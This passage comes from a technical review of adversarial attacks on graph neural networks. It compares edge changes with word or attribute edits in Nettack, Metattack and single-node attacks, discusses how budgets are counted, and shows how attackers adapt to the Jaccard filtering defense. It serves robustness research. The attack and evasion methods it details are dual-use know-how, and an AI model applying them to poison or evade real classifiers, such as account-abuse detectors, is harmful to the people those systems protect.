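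Chen and colleagues trace the weakness to the weighted mean. They use a measure from statistics called the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. For a mean of $n$ values it is $1/(n+1)$, because adding one sufficiently extreme value can move the mean anywhere. For a median it is one half. But the argument applies to attributes as well as links, since an attacker who could set one attribute of an existing neighbor to any value could move the mean just as far. Word attributes are safer only because their entries must be 0 or 1 and so cannot take an extreme value.

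### NetFense's derivation

*NetFense* puts the explanation into algebra. In the linear GCN, flipping attribute $i$ of node $k$ changes the scores of node $v$ by

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vk}(1-2X_{ki})W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the row of weights for attribute $i$ and the bracket is +1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. Flipping an edge turns $\hat{A}$ into $\hat{A}'$. If $X_j$ is node $j$'s row of attributes, the scores change by

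$$\sum_j\left([\hat{A}'^2]_{vj}-[\hat{A}^2]_{vj}\right)X_jW.$$

The first expression has one term, while the second can have a term for every node within two links of $v$, before or after the change. Each of those terms contains the node's entire row of attributes. *NetFense* concludes from this that changing edges has more effect.

The algebra is right for a linear model with fixed weights, but the conclusion is based on the number of terms when it should be based on their sum, since terms can be small or cancel out. In the example, linking the target to a paper that scores +0.9 lowers the average by only 0.02, which is less than the effect of a single contrary word. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) shows more generally that the expected effect of an edge change depends jointly on the graph's structure and on how the nodes' attributes correlate. Edges have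 an advantage because an attacker can choose the most damaging one, and a large graph nearly always contains some paper that scores strongly for another class.

A result in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points the other way. In a linear GCN with $K$ layers, the theorem states, some attribute change can reproduce the effect of any edge change:

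$$\Delta X=(\hat{A}^+)^K(\hat{A}')^KX-X,$$

where $\hat{A}^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\hat{A}$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Take two papers that cite each other and nothing else. The GCN averages the same two rows for both, so it gives them identical scores whatever words they contain. If an attacker deletes the link, the scores can differ, and no edit to the words of the linked pair could achieve that. The formula works when $\hat{A}$ has a true inverse.

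For a single target, though, the attacker can always match a link's effect by changing attributes, because the target's own attributes count toward its score and the attacker can shift them as far as necessary. In the example, the attacker can match the first link by lowering the target's own score by 1.6, which takes 16 contrary words instead of one link.

Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on nonlinear models. They changed links at random on Cora, then searched for attribute changes that would have the same effect on the original graph. For a GCN, the mean squared difference between the two outputs fell from 0.30 to 0.01. They did not count how many attributes the search had changed, a number needed to compare budgets.

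*NetFense* has its own experiment, in which a data owner alters a graph so that outsiders cannot infer a private label, such as a person's hometown, but can still predict a public one. On CiteSeer, with one of the word attributes standing in for the private label, changing edges lowered the model's confidence in that label, while changing attributes hardly affected it. Changing both gave slightly better results than changing edges alone on Cora and on PIT, a network of relations between terrorists. The paper still recommends changing only edges, partly because users fill in their own profiles and an algorithm should not rewrite them.

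### When the gap narrows

The ratio of 16 to 1 depends on words being worth 0.1 each. If the attacker can find a contrary word worth −0.8, adding it to the target lowers the average by 0.2, half as much as the first link does. Six such words would flip the prediction, compared with five links. A word worth −1.6 would have the same effect as the first link. But a paper that already contains several such words scores far below −1.0, so a link to it has a larger effect too. The attacker also has to find six words worth −0.8 or less, and a rule like Nettack's may exclude the ones that look out of place.

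The link's advantage also depends on preprocessing. If the model rescales each paper's attributes to add up to 1, as Kipf and Welling do, adding a word reduces the weight of every other word in the paper. Going from ten words to 11 therefore changes 11 attributes in effect, rather than one, and the target's score drops from 1.0 to 0.82 instead of 0.9. The average then falls by 0.045, and the link's advantage shrinks from a factor of 16 to about nine.

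The gap can disappear when attributes are continuous. Suppose that each paper has 1,000 numeric attributes, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may shift every attribute by up to 0.05. Shifting them all in the harmful direction lowers the target's score by 5 and the average by 1.25, which flips the prediction without changing any links. The two budgets are in different units, so this is not a fair ranking, but it shows that the 16-to-1 ratio is of little use for such data.

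*On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations* (2022) reports such a reversal. Models that treat the passing of information between nodes as a flow, like the spread of heat, were more robust to edge changes than to attribute changes. With attributes between −1 and 1, performance began to break down when the attack shifted the attributes of 60% of the nodes by 0.1 and flipped 60% of the edges. When the attribute shifts were smaller, the models held up even with 80% of nodes and edges changed. However, the attack flipped edges at random, while a real attacker would choose them, so the test probably understates the damage edge changes can do.

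Having many neighbors does not narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues write that the neighbors of a high-degree node easily mask a change to one attribute, but those neighbors also mask a new link. If the target has 99 neighbors instead of three, the contrary word lowers the plain average by 0.001 and the link lowers it by 0.02. Both effects are tiny, but the link's effect is now almost 20 times the word's, up from 16 times. A GCN's weights widen the gap further. In one layer, a new neighbor with no other links gets a weight of 0.07 at this target, compared with 0.01 in a plain average.

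*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that in attacks on single nodes, the number of links an attacker needs to change is usually proportional to the target's number of neighbors.

If averaging protects against attribute attacks, a model that processes the node's own text directly should lose that protection. The results of *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark on graphs whose nodes carry text, fit this prediction. Its GNN-based predictors lost 18.37% of their accuracy on average under edge attacks and 8.28% under changes to the text. The models that pass the node's text to a language model lost more accuracy under text changes than under edge attacks.

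### The Jaccard defense

Wu and colleagues noticed that the attacks repeatedly linked target papers to papers with different words. They first let a GCN learn a weight for each edge during training. On one Cora-ML paper that Nettack had attacked, an ordinary GCN predicted the wrong class with confidence 0.998, while the GCN with learned weights predicted the right one with confidence 0.912. The second GCN had given low weights to most of the links between papers with few or no words in common.

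Their final defense is simpler. Before training, it computes the Jaccard similarity of every linked pair $u$ and $v$,

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words in both papers and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ are the numbers in only one of them. If two papers have 20 words each and share four, the similarity is 4/36, or 0.11, which is about the value for nodes 200 and 1582. In the main tests, the defense deleted only links with a similarity of exactly 0. The table gives the share of 40 targets that the GCN still classified correctly after each attack.

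| Attack | Cora-ML, undefended | Cora-ML, defended | CiteSeer, undefended | CiteSeer, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

The defense barely changed accuracy on clean data, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on CiteSeer, and it added less than eight seconds to training. The targets recovered only partly, with an average margin on Cora-ML between 0.24 and 0.42, compared with 0.69 before any attack. Even so, such a crude rule would not have worked this well unless most of the damage came from links between papers with no words in common.

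Jin and colleagues later tested the defense against Metattack, with changes amounting to 25% of the edges. On CiteSeer, accuracy was 72.53% with the defense and 44.32% without it, so the defense prevented nearly all the damage. On Cora, the defense raised accuracy from 38.44% to 64.56%, still well below the 83.10% reached on the clean graph. The defense cannot run on PolBlogs, which has no attributes to compare.

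All these attacks were designed without the defense in mind. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted attacks to seven defenses, including the Jaccard defense, and found that every defense was less robust than its original paper had reported. Most gave little or no improvement over an undefended GCN. The team needed about half an hour to build a first working attack on the Jaccard defense, because the attacker only has to ignore links that the filter would delete and choose the best of the rest.

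That attack changes only links, but the filter also gives an attacker a reason to edit words. In the earlier example, suppose that the most damaging paper has no words in common with the target, so the filter would delete a link between them. The attacker can copy one contrary word from that paper into the target and then add the link. The similarity is now above 0, so the link survives and the average falls by 0.42. That is 0.21 per change, still more than eight times the effect of changing a word alone. A stricter filter forces the attacker to copy more words. If it deletes links with a similarity of 0.1 or less, two papers with ten words each and none in common need three copied words to pass. Attackers who add new nodes have even more freedom, because they can choose attributes that resemble those of the intended neighbors.

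Word edits can also make the filter remove genuine links. If two papers on the same topic share only one word, an attacker can delete that word from one of them, and the filter will remove the link between them. The word edit then has the same effect as deleting an edge, which it cannot have on an undefended GCN.

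## Metattack (2019): what an attribute change should cost against an edge change

Nettack chooses its changes using a surrogate model with fixed weights, and it was strongest when it could change both words and edges. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published a year later, accounts for how training on the altered graph changes the weights. In its one test with words, changing both words and edges was slightly less effective than changing edges alone. Zügner and Günnemann attributed this to the budget, which counted a word change the same as an edge change.

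### How Metattack poisons a graph

Metattack tries to make a model as inaccurate as possible after someone trains it on the altered graph $G'$. That puts one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{G'}L_{\text{atk}}(f_{\theta^*}(G'))\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(G')).$$

$\theta^*$ denotes the weights that training on $G'$ produces. The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test papers, so in the strongest version, the attacker first trains a model on the clean graph and uses its predictions for the unlabeled papers as their labels. $L_{\text{atk}}$ is then minus the loss on those papers.

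A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that someone fixes before training. Researchers had already tuned hyperparameters by differentiating through training, which means applying the chain rule backward from the final loss through every training step. Metattack treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter. It trains the linear surrogate for 100 steps and computes the slope of the final loss $L$ on the unlabeled papers with respect to each entry, called the meta-gradient. The score of a change is

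$$S(u,v)=(1-2A_{uv})\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}},$$

where the bracket reverses the sign for existing links, which an attacker can only remove. Metattack makes the allowed change with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until the budget runs out.

Metattack does most of its damage by changing the weights the model learns in training. When Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML but used weights trained on the clean graph, accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. With weights trained on the altered graph, the model classified only about half the papers correctly, even on the clean graph. Word changes could do harm in the same way. Adding a word to a few labeled papers changes the weight the model learns for that word, which affects every paper that contains it. The averaging argument from the integrated-gradients study assumes fixed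 weights, so it omits this effect.

### The combined test

The test used CiteSeer because its attributes are binary, so the same greedy procedure works for attributes and edges. The budget was 10% of the number of edges, or about 375 changes, and at each step the combined attack made the attribute or edge change with the highest score. The table gives misclassification rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

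| Attack | GCN | CLN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 ± 0.9 | 28.3 ± 0.8 |
| Edges only | 38.6 ± 1.0 | 35.3 ± 0.7 |
| Edges and attributes | 37.2 ± 1.1 | 34.2 ± 0.7 |

The intervals for the two attacks overlap on both models. For the GCN, they run from 37.6 to 39.6 for edges only and from 36.1 to 38.3 for the combined attack. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If the results are independent, the gap is roughly 1.4 ± 1.5 points for the GCN and 1.1 ± 1.0 for CLN, which is borderline for both models. It is safer to conclude that adding words didn't help the attack than that it hurt.

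Zügner and Günnemann did not include an attack on attributes alone, and they don't report how many of the combined attack's 375 changes were word changes. Without that number, we can't tell how much damage a word change did compared with an edge change. Edges alone raised the GCN's error by 10.1 points, and the combined attack raised it by 8.7. If damage is proportional to the number of changes, about 50 word changes that did no damage would explain the gap. If half the changes were word changes, each must have done, on average, more than 70% as much damage as an edge change.

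The test is therefore poor evidence about attribute attacks on their own, but papers still repeat the wider claim that edge attacks work better, with little qualification. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) focuses on edges because structural poisoning "has proven more effective" than poisoning attributes.

### How more options can weaken an attack

With a perfect search, the combined attack could never do worse than an attack on edges alone. Metattack's search is greedy, so the combined attack can do worse even when every score is exact. Suppose two edge changes each do 1 unit of damage alone but 5 together, an attribute change does 2, and the budget is two changes. If only edge changes are allowed, the attacker picks one and then the other, for a total of 5. If attribute changes are also allowed, the attacker picks the attribute change first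 because 2 is more than 1, then adds an edge change, for a total of 3.

The scores are also approximate, because a meta-gradient is a slope, which can differ from the effect of a full flip. *EvA* (2025), which attacks graphs by evolutionary search, points out that gradients also ignore how changes interact. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* uses the meta-gradient only to shortlist edges, then scores them with integrated gradients. The gradient for a word change gives its exact effect in Nettack's linear surrogate, but not when it is computed through 100 steps of training.

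Adding candidates makes such errors more harmful. CiteSeer has about 2.2 million pairs of papers to link or unlink, and 7.8 million word entries. The highest of ten million uncertain scores is likely to be an overestimate, and a word change with an overestimated score uses budget that could have gone to a useful link change.

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an attack that injects nodes, includes a theoretical argument for the opposite result. It models the damage from small changes as

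$$L_Ed_E+L_Xd_X+\gamma d_Ed_X,$$

where $d_E$ and $d_X$ are the amounts of edge and attribute change, $L_E$ and $L_X$ are their strengths, and $\gamma$ measures how much they reinforce each other. It concludes that mixing the two does more damage under any fixed total budget. The formula doesn't imply this. With $L_E=10$, $L_X=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and a budget of 10, changing only edges does 100 units of damage, while nine edge changes and one attribute change do 95.5. Mixing helps only if $\gamma$ times the budget exceeds the difference between $L_E$ and $L_X$. If links are much stronger than words, the formula is compatible with Metattack's result.

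Zügner and Günnemann blame the budget, which counts an attribute change the same as an edge change. This explains why attribute changes added little, since they have less effect than edge changes but use as much of the budget. It doesn't by itself explain why allowing them made the attack worse, because the attacker could still have changed only edges. Equal counting combined with search errors can explain it, because each badly chosen attribute change uses up budget that could have gone to an edge change. If an attribute change used a tenth as much of the budget, each mistake would lose the attacker only a tenth of an edge change. The attack would then have to rank changes by score divided by the budget they use.

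Zügner and Günnemann left to future work a framework that weights attribute changes and edge changes differently. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) later defined a distance with a separate weight for each. Some fields still lack a comparison of the two kinds of attack. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) proposes, as future work, to compare attacks on the links between accounts, on details such as transaction amounts and times, and on both, with a separate budget for each kind of change.

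### What the budget measures

The way changes are counted can reverse the ranking of attribute and edge attacks, even when the model stays the same. In the earlier example, a paper with three neighbors changes predicted class after either 41 contrary words or five links to papers that score −1.0. The links use less of the budget if it limits changed entries. If it limits the number of papers touched, the words use less, because they are all in one paper while the links involve six.

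A limit on the size of a change requires continuous attributes. If each paper has 1,000 numeric attributes, as in the earlier example, shifting all of the target paper's attributes by just over 0.04 in the harmful direction flips the prediction. The size in the table is the Frobenius norm, with each link counted once. The last row is based on the assumption that adding a link takes as much effort as changing ten words.

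| Budget measures | Cost of attribute attack | Cost of edge attack | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entries | 41 | 5 | Edges |
| Papers touched | 1 | 6 | Attributes |
| Size of the change | 1.3 | 2.2 | Attributes |
| Effort | 41 | 50 | Attributes |

The effort row depends entirely on how many word changes are assumed to take as much effort as one link change. Below about eight, changing the links again takes less effort. The real ratio varies because a person can usually rewrite their own profile alone but may need someone else to accept a connection. Wang and colleagues account for effort in their bandit attack, which changes only edges. They give each edge its own cost between 1 and 5, and limit both the total cost and the number of edges the attacker can change.

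A size limit favors attribute changes because it allows many small ones. Under the Frobenius norm, an attacker can replace one flip with 100 shifts of 0.1 and stay within the same limit, since $100\times0.1^2=1$, but the total movement rises from 1 to 10. In general, replacing a flip with $n$ equal shifts of the same combined norm multiplies the total movement by $\sqrt{n}$. Mafi and colleagues derive the most damaging attribute change of a given size for a linear GCN. It moves every node's attributes in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's number of links, including the self-link.

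Their results show how much the rule matters. With five flipped words in the target paper, their attack changed the prediction for 23.0% of targets on Cora and 19.5% on CiteSeer, while an attribute-only version of Nettack changed 19.5% and 10.5%. When they instead allowed changes with a total Frobenius norm of 10 across the whole attribute matrix, the GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 16.0% on Cora and from 69.9% to 15.4% on CiteSeer. 100 flips have the same norm, which is one flip for every 27 papers in Cora. The experiments also differ in that one attacks papers singly and the other attacks them all at once, but 100 whole-word edits could hardly have lowered accuracy that far across Cora's 2,708 papers.

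A limit on the number of edited nodes can still allow many attribute changes. *GAIM* (2024) limits both the share of nodes the attacker may edit and the share of attributes per node. Editing 5% of the nodes, with up to 2% of the attributes in each, cut average accuracy on three citation networks to 24.5%. On Cora, those percentages allow about 3,900 attribute changes in a graph with 5,278 edges. Accuracy depended more on the node limit than on the attribute limit, whose effect leveled off.

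Two studies of injected nodes limit attributes in different ways and disagree on whether the attribute limit or the edge limit matters more. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) limits the number of attributes on each new node, and found that raising this limit helped the attacker less than raising the limit on edges. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) limits how far the attributes may shift, and found that the attribute limit mattered more than the edge limit. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the type of attribute limit may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

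### The price of imitating a link

If some attribute change always had the same effect as a given edge, the size of that change would be a natural measure of how much of the attack budget the edge should use. A theorem by Wang and colleagues, in their work on unsupervised learning, describes such a change for a linear GCN. The theorem does not set a budget, and the change can be large.

Suppose two papers have no links and each contains ten words that the other lacks. Without links, $\hat{A}$ is the identity matrix, so the formula is exact. Linking the papers makes the GCN average their rows. The attacker can imitate this only by writing the average into both papers, which means changing 20 entries in each by 0.5. One link therefore has the same effect as 40 changed entries, and the Frobenius norm of the change is 3.2 for the attributes compared with 1 for the link. If the attributes must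 be 0 or 1, the attacker can't imitate the link, because the average contains entries of 0.5.

In a connected graph, the required attribute change can be much larger. The eigenvalues of $\hat{A}$ are the factors by which one round of averaging shrinks different patterns in the data. The formula reverses two rounds, so it divides by the squares of these eigenvalues, and an eigenvalue of 0.05 multiplies the required change by 400. The change may also extend to papers far from the new link.

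An attacker rarely needs an exact imitation, though. The formula reproduces every paper's output whatever weights the model has, but an attack on one paper only has to change that paper's margin. In the earlier example, 16 contrary words lowered the average as much as the first link did, and 41 flipped the prediction.

Wang and colleagues wanted the result for a defense that trains the model against attribute changes only, because searching over links takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. The training rescales every paper's row to length 1 and limits how far each row may move. In the two-paper example, imitating the link moves each rescaled row by 0.71, so a smaller limit would leave that link out of the training. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a model trained against small attribute changes will resist edge attacks.

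### When new links change the right answer

A budget is supposed to keep an attack small enough that a node's original label is still correct. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested whether the usual edge budgets do this in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Real datasets don't show a node's true class after an attack, so they generated graphs from known rules, which determine the most likely class for any node before or after an attack. Each graph has two classes, and two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which matches the average numbers of links in Cora. The attributes come from two overlapping bell curves.

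The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker linked them to nodes of the other class. Without the links, the best possible classifier is right 68% of the time when attributes are weak and 93% of the time when they are strong.

| Links added | Weak attributes | Strong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 |
| Node's existing links plus two | 99.4 | 51.7 |

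The last row is the budget from the 2018 Nettack experiments. A classifier that changes its prediction for such a node may be responding correctly to new evidence, but the experiment would count this as a successful attack. Nettack's test on link counts doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can take a link between two papers on one topic and a link between two papers on another, and swap their endpoints. Every paper keeps its number of links, but both links now join papers on different topics.

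Gosch and colleagues also found the reverse error, in which a model keeps its prediction after the true class has changed. They call this over-robustness. With attributes weaker than those in the table and a budget equal to the node's number of links, it accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% against Nettack. They also found genuine adversarial examples under the same budgets, so the edge attacks do expose real errors. The study covers only edge changes on synthetic graphs. On Cora-ML, they could only conjecture that some of the most stable predictions are over-robust.

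The objection applies more to direct attacks than to Metattack. On Cora-ML, 87% of Metattack's changes link papers of different classes or unlink papers of the same class, and these changes alter the true class fastest in the synthetic graphs. But a baseline called DICE makes the same kinds of changes at random and does less damage. With a 10% budget on CiteSeer, it raised the GCN's error only to 29.7%, compared with 38.6% for Metattack. Weights trained on the clean graph also still worked on the graph Metattack altered. Most of Metattack's damage therefore seems to come from spoiled training, and its advantage with edges probably doesn't come from changing the nodes' true classes.

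Changing words can also change a paper's correct class, since adding 41 words typical of another class to a ten-word abstract would make it a different paper. A fair budget would count each change by how much it alters the evidence about the true class. In the synthetic graphs, a link is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes. If words occur independently, a rare word that is 4.2 times as common in one class as in the other gives about as much evidence as one link. It is then reasonable to count a change to that word the same as a change to a link. A change to a word equally common in both classes should use almost none of the budget.

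## The single-node attack (2020–2022): editing one node's words against changing one edge

Nettack and Metattack count attribute and edge changes against one budget, which makes it hard to see how much damage each can do alone. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested them separately in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*. Their attacker controls one node and either edits some of its attributes or adds or removes one edge. On two citation networks, editing a random node's words (up to 14 in one network and 37 in the other) did about as much damage to a GCN as changing one edge. When the attacker could choose where to attack, changing an edge did far more damage. On a Twitter network and with some other models, attribute edits did more.

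### One attacker node

In the paper's example, a social network uses a GNN to detect malicious accounts. An attacker publishes a harmless-looking post that changes the attacker's own attributes, and the GNN then blocks another user. This is an evasion attack. Finkelshtein and colleagues published the final version of the paper in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2022.

In the basic attack on attributes, the attacker controls a random node, other than the target, that is close enough to influence the target. For a two-layer model, that means within two links. The attacker also needs gradients, either from the model itself or from a substitute trained on its outputs.

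For binary attributes, the attacker computes how steeply the target's loss rises with each attribute of the attacker's node, flips the attribute with the largest gradient, and repeats this until the prediction changes or the attacker has flipped 1% of the attributes. That limit is 14 words on Cora, where an average record contains only about 19, and 37 on CiteSeer, where the average is about 33. Finkelshtein and colleagues nevertheless call such changes slight. The attack also doesn't check, as Nettack does, whether the words look out of place.

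For continuous attributes, the attacker keeps a vector of changes $\eta$ and repeats the step

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\gamma\nabla_\eta J,$$

where $J$ is the target's loss and $\gamma$ is the step size. After each step, the attacker cuts any change larger than $\varepsilon_\infty$ back to that limit and keeps only the largest changes, up to a set number of attributes. On PubMed, the attacker could shift 25 of the 500 attributes by up to 0.04 each. The attack takes at most 20 steps.

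The edge attack considers the attacker node's existing edges and possible new ones to the target's neighborhood. It gives each missing edge a weight of 0 and each existing edge a weight of 1, computes the gradient of the loss for every weight, and flips the edge that the gradients suggest would do the most damage. Because it does this only once and doesn't test the flips, inaccurate gradients can lead it to choose the wrong edge, whereas the attribute attack can adjust after every step.

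### Results on a GCN

The table gives the GCN's test accuracy in percent. "Chosen" means that the attacker used gradients to pick the node or edge.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Attributes, random node | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| One edge, random node | 70.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 82.7 |
| Attributes, chosen node | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
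| One edge, chosen | 29.7 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 82.0 |
| Attributes, target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

With a random node, changing one edge did about as much damage as changing up to 14 words on Cora and up to 37 on CiteSeer. The actual numbers of word changes are probably lower, because the attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. If the limit of 20 steps also applied to binary attributes, the attacker could not have made all 37 changes. The ratio of 20 words to one edge that Wang and colleagues attributed to Nettack is therefore plausible for this kind of attack.

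PubMed allows a different estimate. When five random nodes each edited their attributes, accuracy fell to 59.7%, exactly as with one edge. One edge thus matched up to 125 small numerical changes spread over five records. (A second table in the paper puts accuracy after the same edge attack at 65.1%, which would be equivalent to three or four nodes.)

These rates apply only when the attacker cannot choose the node or edge. On Cora, choosing the node improved the attribute attack by seven points, while choosing the edge improved the edge attack by 41. The effect of a new edge depends on the attributes of the node it connects to the target. A random attacker node adds only its own attributes, whereas a search over the whole graph can find a paper that scores strongly for the wrong class.

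The edges chosen by gradient overturned about 63% of the GCN's correct predictions on Cora and 83% on CiteSeer. These results are credible because, in the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues, one added edge could change about 80% of predictions on Cora and 85% on CiteSeer. On CiteSeer, the gradient-chosen edges therefore changed nearly as many predictions as possible.

Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Choosing the attacker node cuts accuracy by an average of 23 points over the four datasets, and the 35 points that Finkelshtein and colleagues give in their introduction is true only on Twitter. They also conclude that their edge attack beats Nettack's influencer attack on CiteSeer, where they list accuracy under Nettack as 62%. That number matches the 2018 result for selected targets on a retrained model, where accuracy was 88% before the attack. Nettack therefore cut accuracy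 by 26 points, compared with 20 for one edge at a random node, although Nettack had a larger budget.

### Where the attacker may strike

The edge attacker may change any edge in the graph, including one attached to the target, while the attribute attacker must edit a node other than the target. Only the edge attacker can therefore act at the most sensitive place in the graph.

The attack in the last row of the table, which edits the target's own attributes, is a closer match for the chosen edge. Against it, the edge's lead shrinks from 35 points to 24 on Cora, from 26 to 12 on CiteSeer, and from 53 to 31 on PubMed. The edge attack is still stronger on all three networks, and it makes one change where the attribute attack makes as many as 37. But a good part of the gap between the two "chosen" rows comes from the rule about the target.

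The comparison with a random node is also uneven. A node two links away can use its one edge to connect to the target or to one of the target's neighbors, but editing its words leaves it where it is. Finkelshtein and colleagues tested attribute edits from nodes that were not direct neighbors, and accuracy fell only to 76.5% on Cora and 61.2% on CiteSeer. An edge can therefore improve the node's position as well as add new content, yet the two attacks still tied on these datasets.

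### The reversal on Twitter

On the Twitter dataset, editing a node chosen by the attacker lowered accuracy to 53.9%, while changing a chosen edge lowered it only to 82.0%. When the node was random, changing an edge lowered accuracy slightly more than editing the node.

The network comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues, 2018) and links 100,386 users by their retweets. Annotators labeled 544 users as hateful and 4,427 as normal. Calling every labeled user normal would be right 89.1% of the time, which is also the GCN's accuracy before any attack. That accuracy therefore doesn't show that the GCN had learned to recognize hateful users, although the model can't have predicted "normal" regardless of its input, since the attacks changed its predictions.

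The test set has only 249 users, so each user accounts for 0.4 points. With a random node, the edge attack leads by about seven users. With a chosen node, the attribute attack leads by about 70, though the result for the chosen node varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. If the test set has the usual mix of hateful and normal users, about 27 are hateful. The attribute attack overturned about 88 correct predictions, so most of the users affected must have been normal users whom the GCN now classified as hateful.

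Twitter users average 45.6 links, compared with 3.9 for papers in Cora. For a user with 45 links, one layer of a GCN gives the user's own attributes a weight of only 0.02. A neighbor with no other links gets 0.10, nearly five times as much. This would explain why editing a chosen neighbor did far more damage than editing the target, which left accuracy at 80.1%. Choosing the target's neighbor with the fewest links lowered accuracy to 55.8% and worked almost as well as using gradients. *Structack* (2021), a study of edge attacks, also attributes the strength of poorly connected attackers to this weighting.

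A well-placed neighbor explains how the attribute attack could succeed, but a new edge to a user with few links would also get a large weight. The limit on attribute changes may matter more. Each attribute is the frequency of one of 10,000 words, and the average nonzero value is 0.0009. In the appendix, the attacker can change 1,000 words by up to 0.01 each, about 11 times that average. This breaks the paper's rule that changes should be smaller than the average value and affect fewer words than the average record contains (about 520).

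The attribute attacker may shift the record by a total of 10, while the entries of an average record add up to about 0.5, so the attacker can make one record about 20 times as large as a normal one. If the entries are shares of the user's words, they cannot add up to more than 1, so nobody could write posts that produce the full change. An edge attacker has to use other people's records as they are.

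It is unclear which limit the experiment used. The main text gives 0.1 for both continuous datasets, while the appendix gives 0.04 for PubMed and 0.01 for Twitter. A limit of 0.1 would be more than 100 times the average value on Twitter. Until someone repeats the test with changes of a normal size, the Twitter result is better evidence about the effect of a loose limit than about how editing words compares with changing edges in general.

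### Other models

The order also changes on the citation networks when the model is not a GCN. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbor. GraphSAGE usually processes a node's own representation separately from an average over its neighbors. Before any attack, the accuracy of both models was within four points of the GCN's on every citation network. The table again shows accuracy in percent, here under the attacks with a chosen node and a chosen edge.

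| Model | Cora, attributes | Cora, edge | CiteSeer, attributes | CiteSeer, edge | PubMed, attributes | PubMed, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.4 | 29.7 | 37.5 | 11.9 | 68.5 | 15.3 |
| GAT | 58.2 | 67.8 | 37.0 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.2 | 48.9 | 28.1 | 40.4 | 46.5 | 64.7 |

Attribute edits were stronger in five of the six comparisons on GAT and GraphSAGE. The rule about the target can't explain this, since it favors edges. The linear form of the GCN behaves like the GCN itself. On Cora, its accuracy was 60.4% after attribute edits and 29.7% after one edge was changed. Nettack and Metattack both use that linear form to select their changes, so the early evidence that edge attacks are stronger came from the kind of model on which changing a single edge does the most damage.

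Part of the difference may be real. A GAT can learn to give a suspicious new neighbor a low weight, much like the GCN with learned edge weights that resisted Nettack in the integrated-gradients study. But the edge search also seems to have failed on these models. On PubMed, the best edge found by searching the whole graph left GraphSAGE at 64.7%, while an edge at a random node left it at 64.2%. The whole-graph search includes every edge available to a random node, so a good search should have done much better. GAT shows a similar lack of improvement on all three datasets.

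The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also suggests that GraphSAGE is not very resistant to edge changes. It was the hardest of their four undefended models to attack, but only by a modest margin. Averaged over one to five changes on the three citation networks, Nettack made GraphSAGE misclassify 44.8% of targets at test time, compared with 51.2% for the GCN. The single-edge results for GAT and GraphSAGE are therefore probably too favorable to these models. They still refute the idea that changing an edge is more effective than editing a node's words under every model and search method.

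When Finkelshtein and colleagues raised the limit on attribute changes in PubMed from 0.04 toward 0.3, GAT's accuracy dropped sharply, while GCN's and GraphSAGE's fell less. For GIN, a model that adds up neighbors' representations, changing a chosen edge did more damage than editing a chosen node's attributes. The GIN results are hard to trust, though, because the model classified only 57.7% of Cora papers correctly before any attack, and two random attacker nodes did less damage to it than one.

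### Takahashi's attack from two links away

Attribute attacks can look much stronger under a different limit. In *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Takahashi (2020) edited the attributes of a single node up to two links from the target and reported a 99% success rate. The attack also had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

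The method, called PoisonProbe, searches for the smallest change that works. If $x$ is the attacker node's original record and $x'$ is the edited one, it minimizes

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_2+\lambda\max\left(0,\max_{i\neq t}Z_i-Z_t\right),$$

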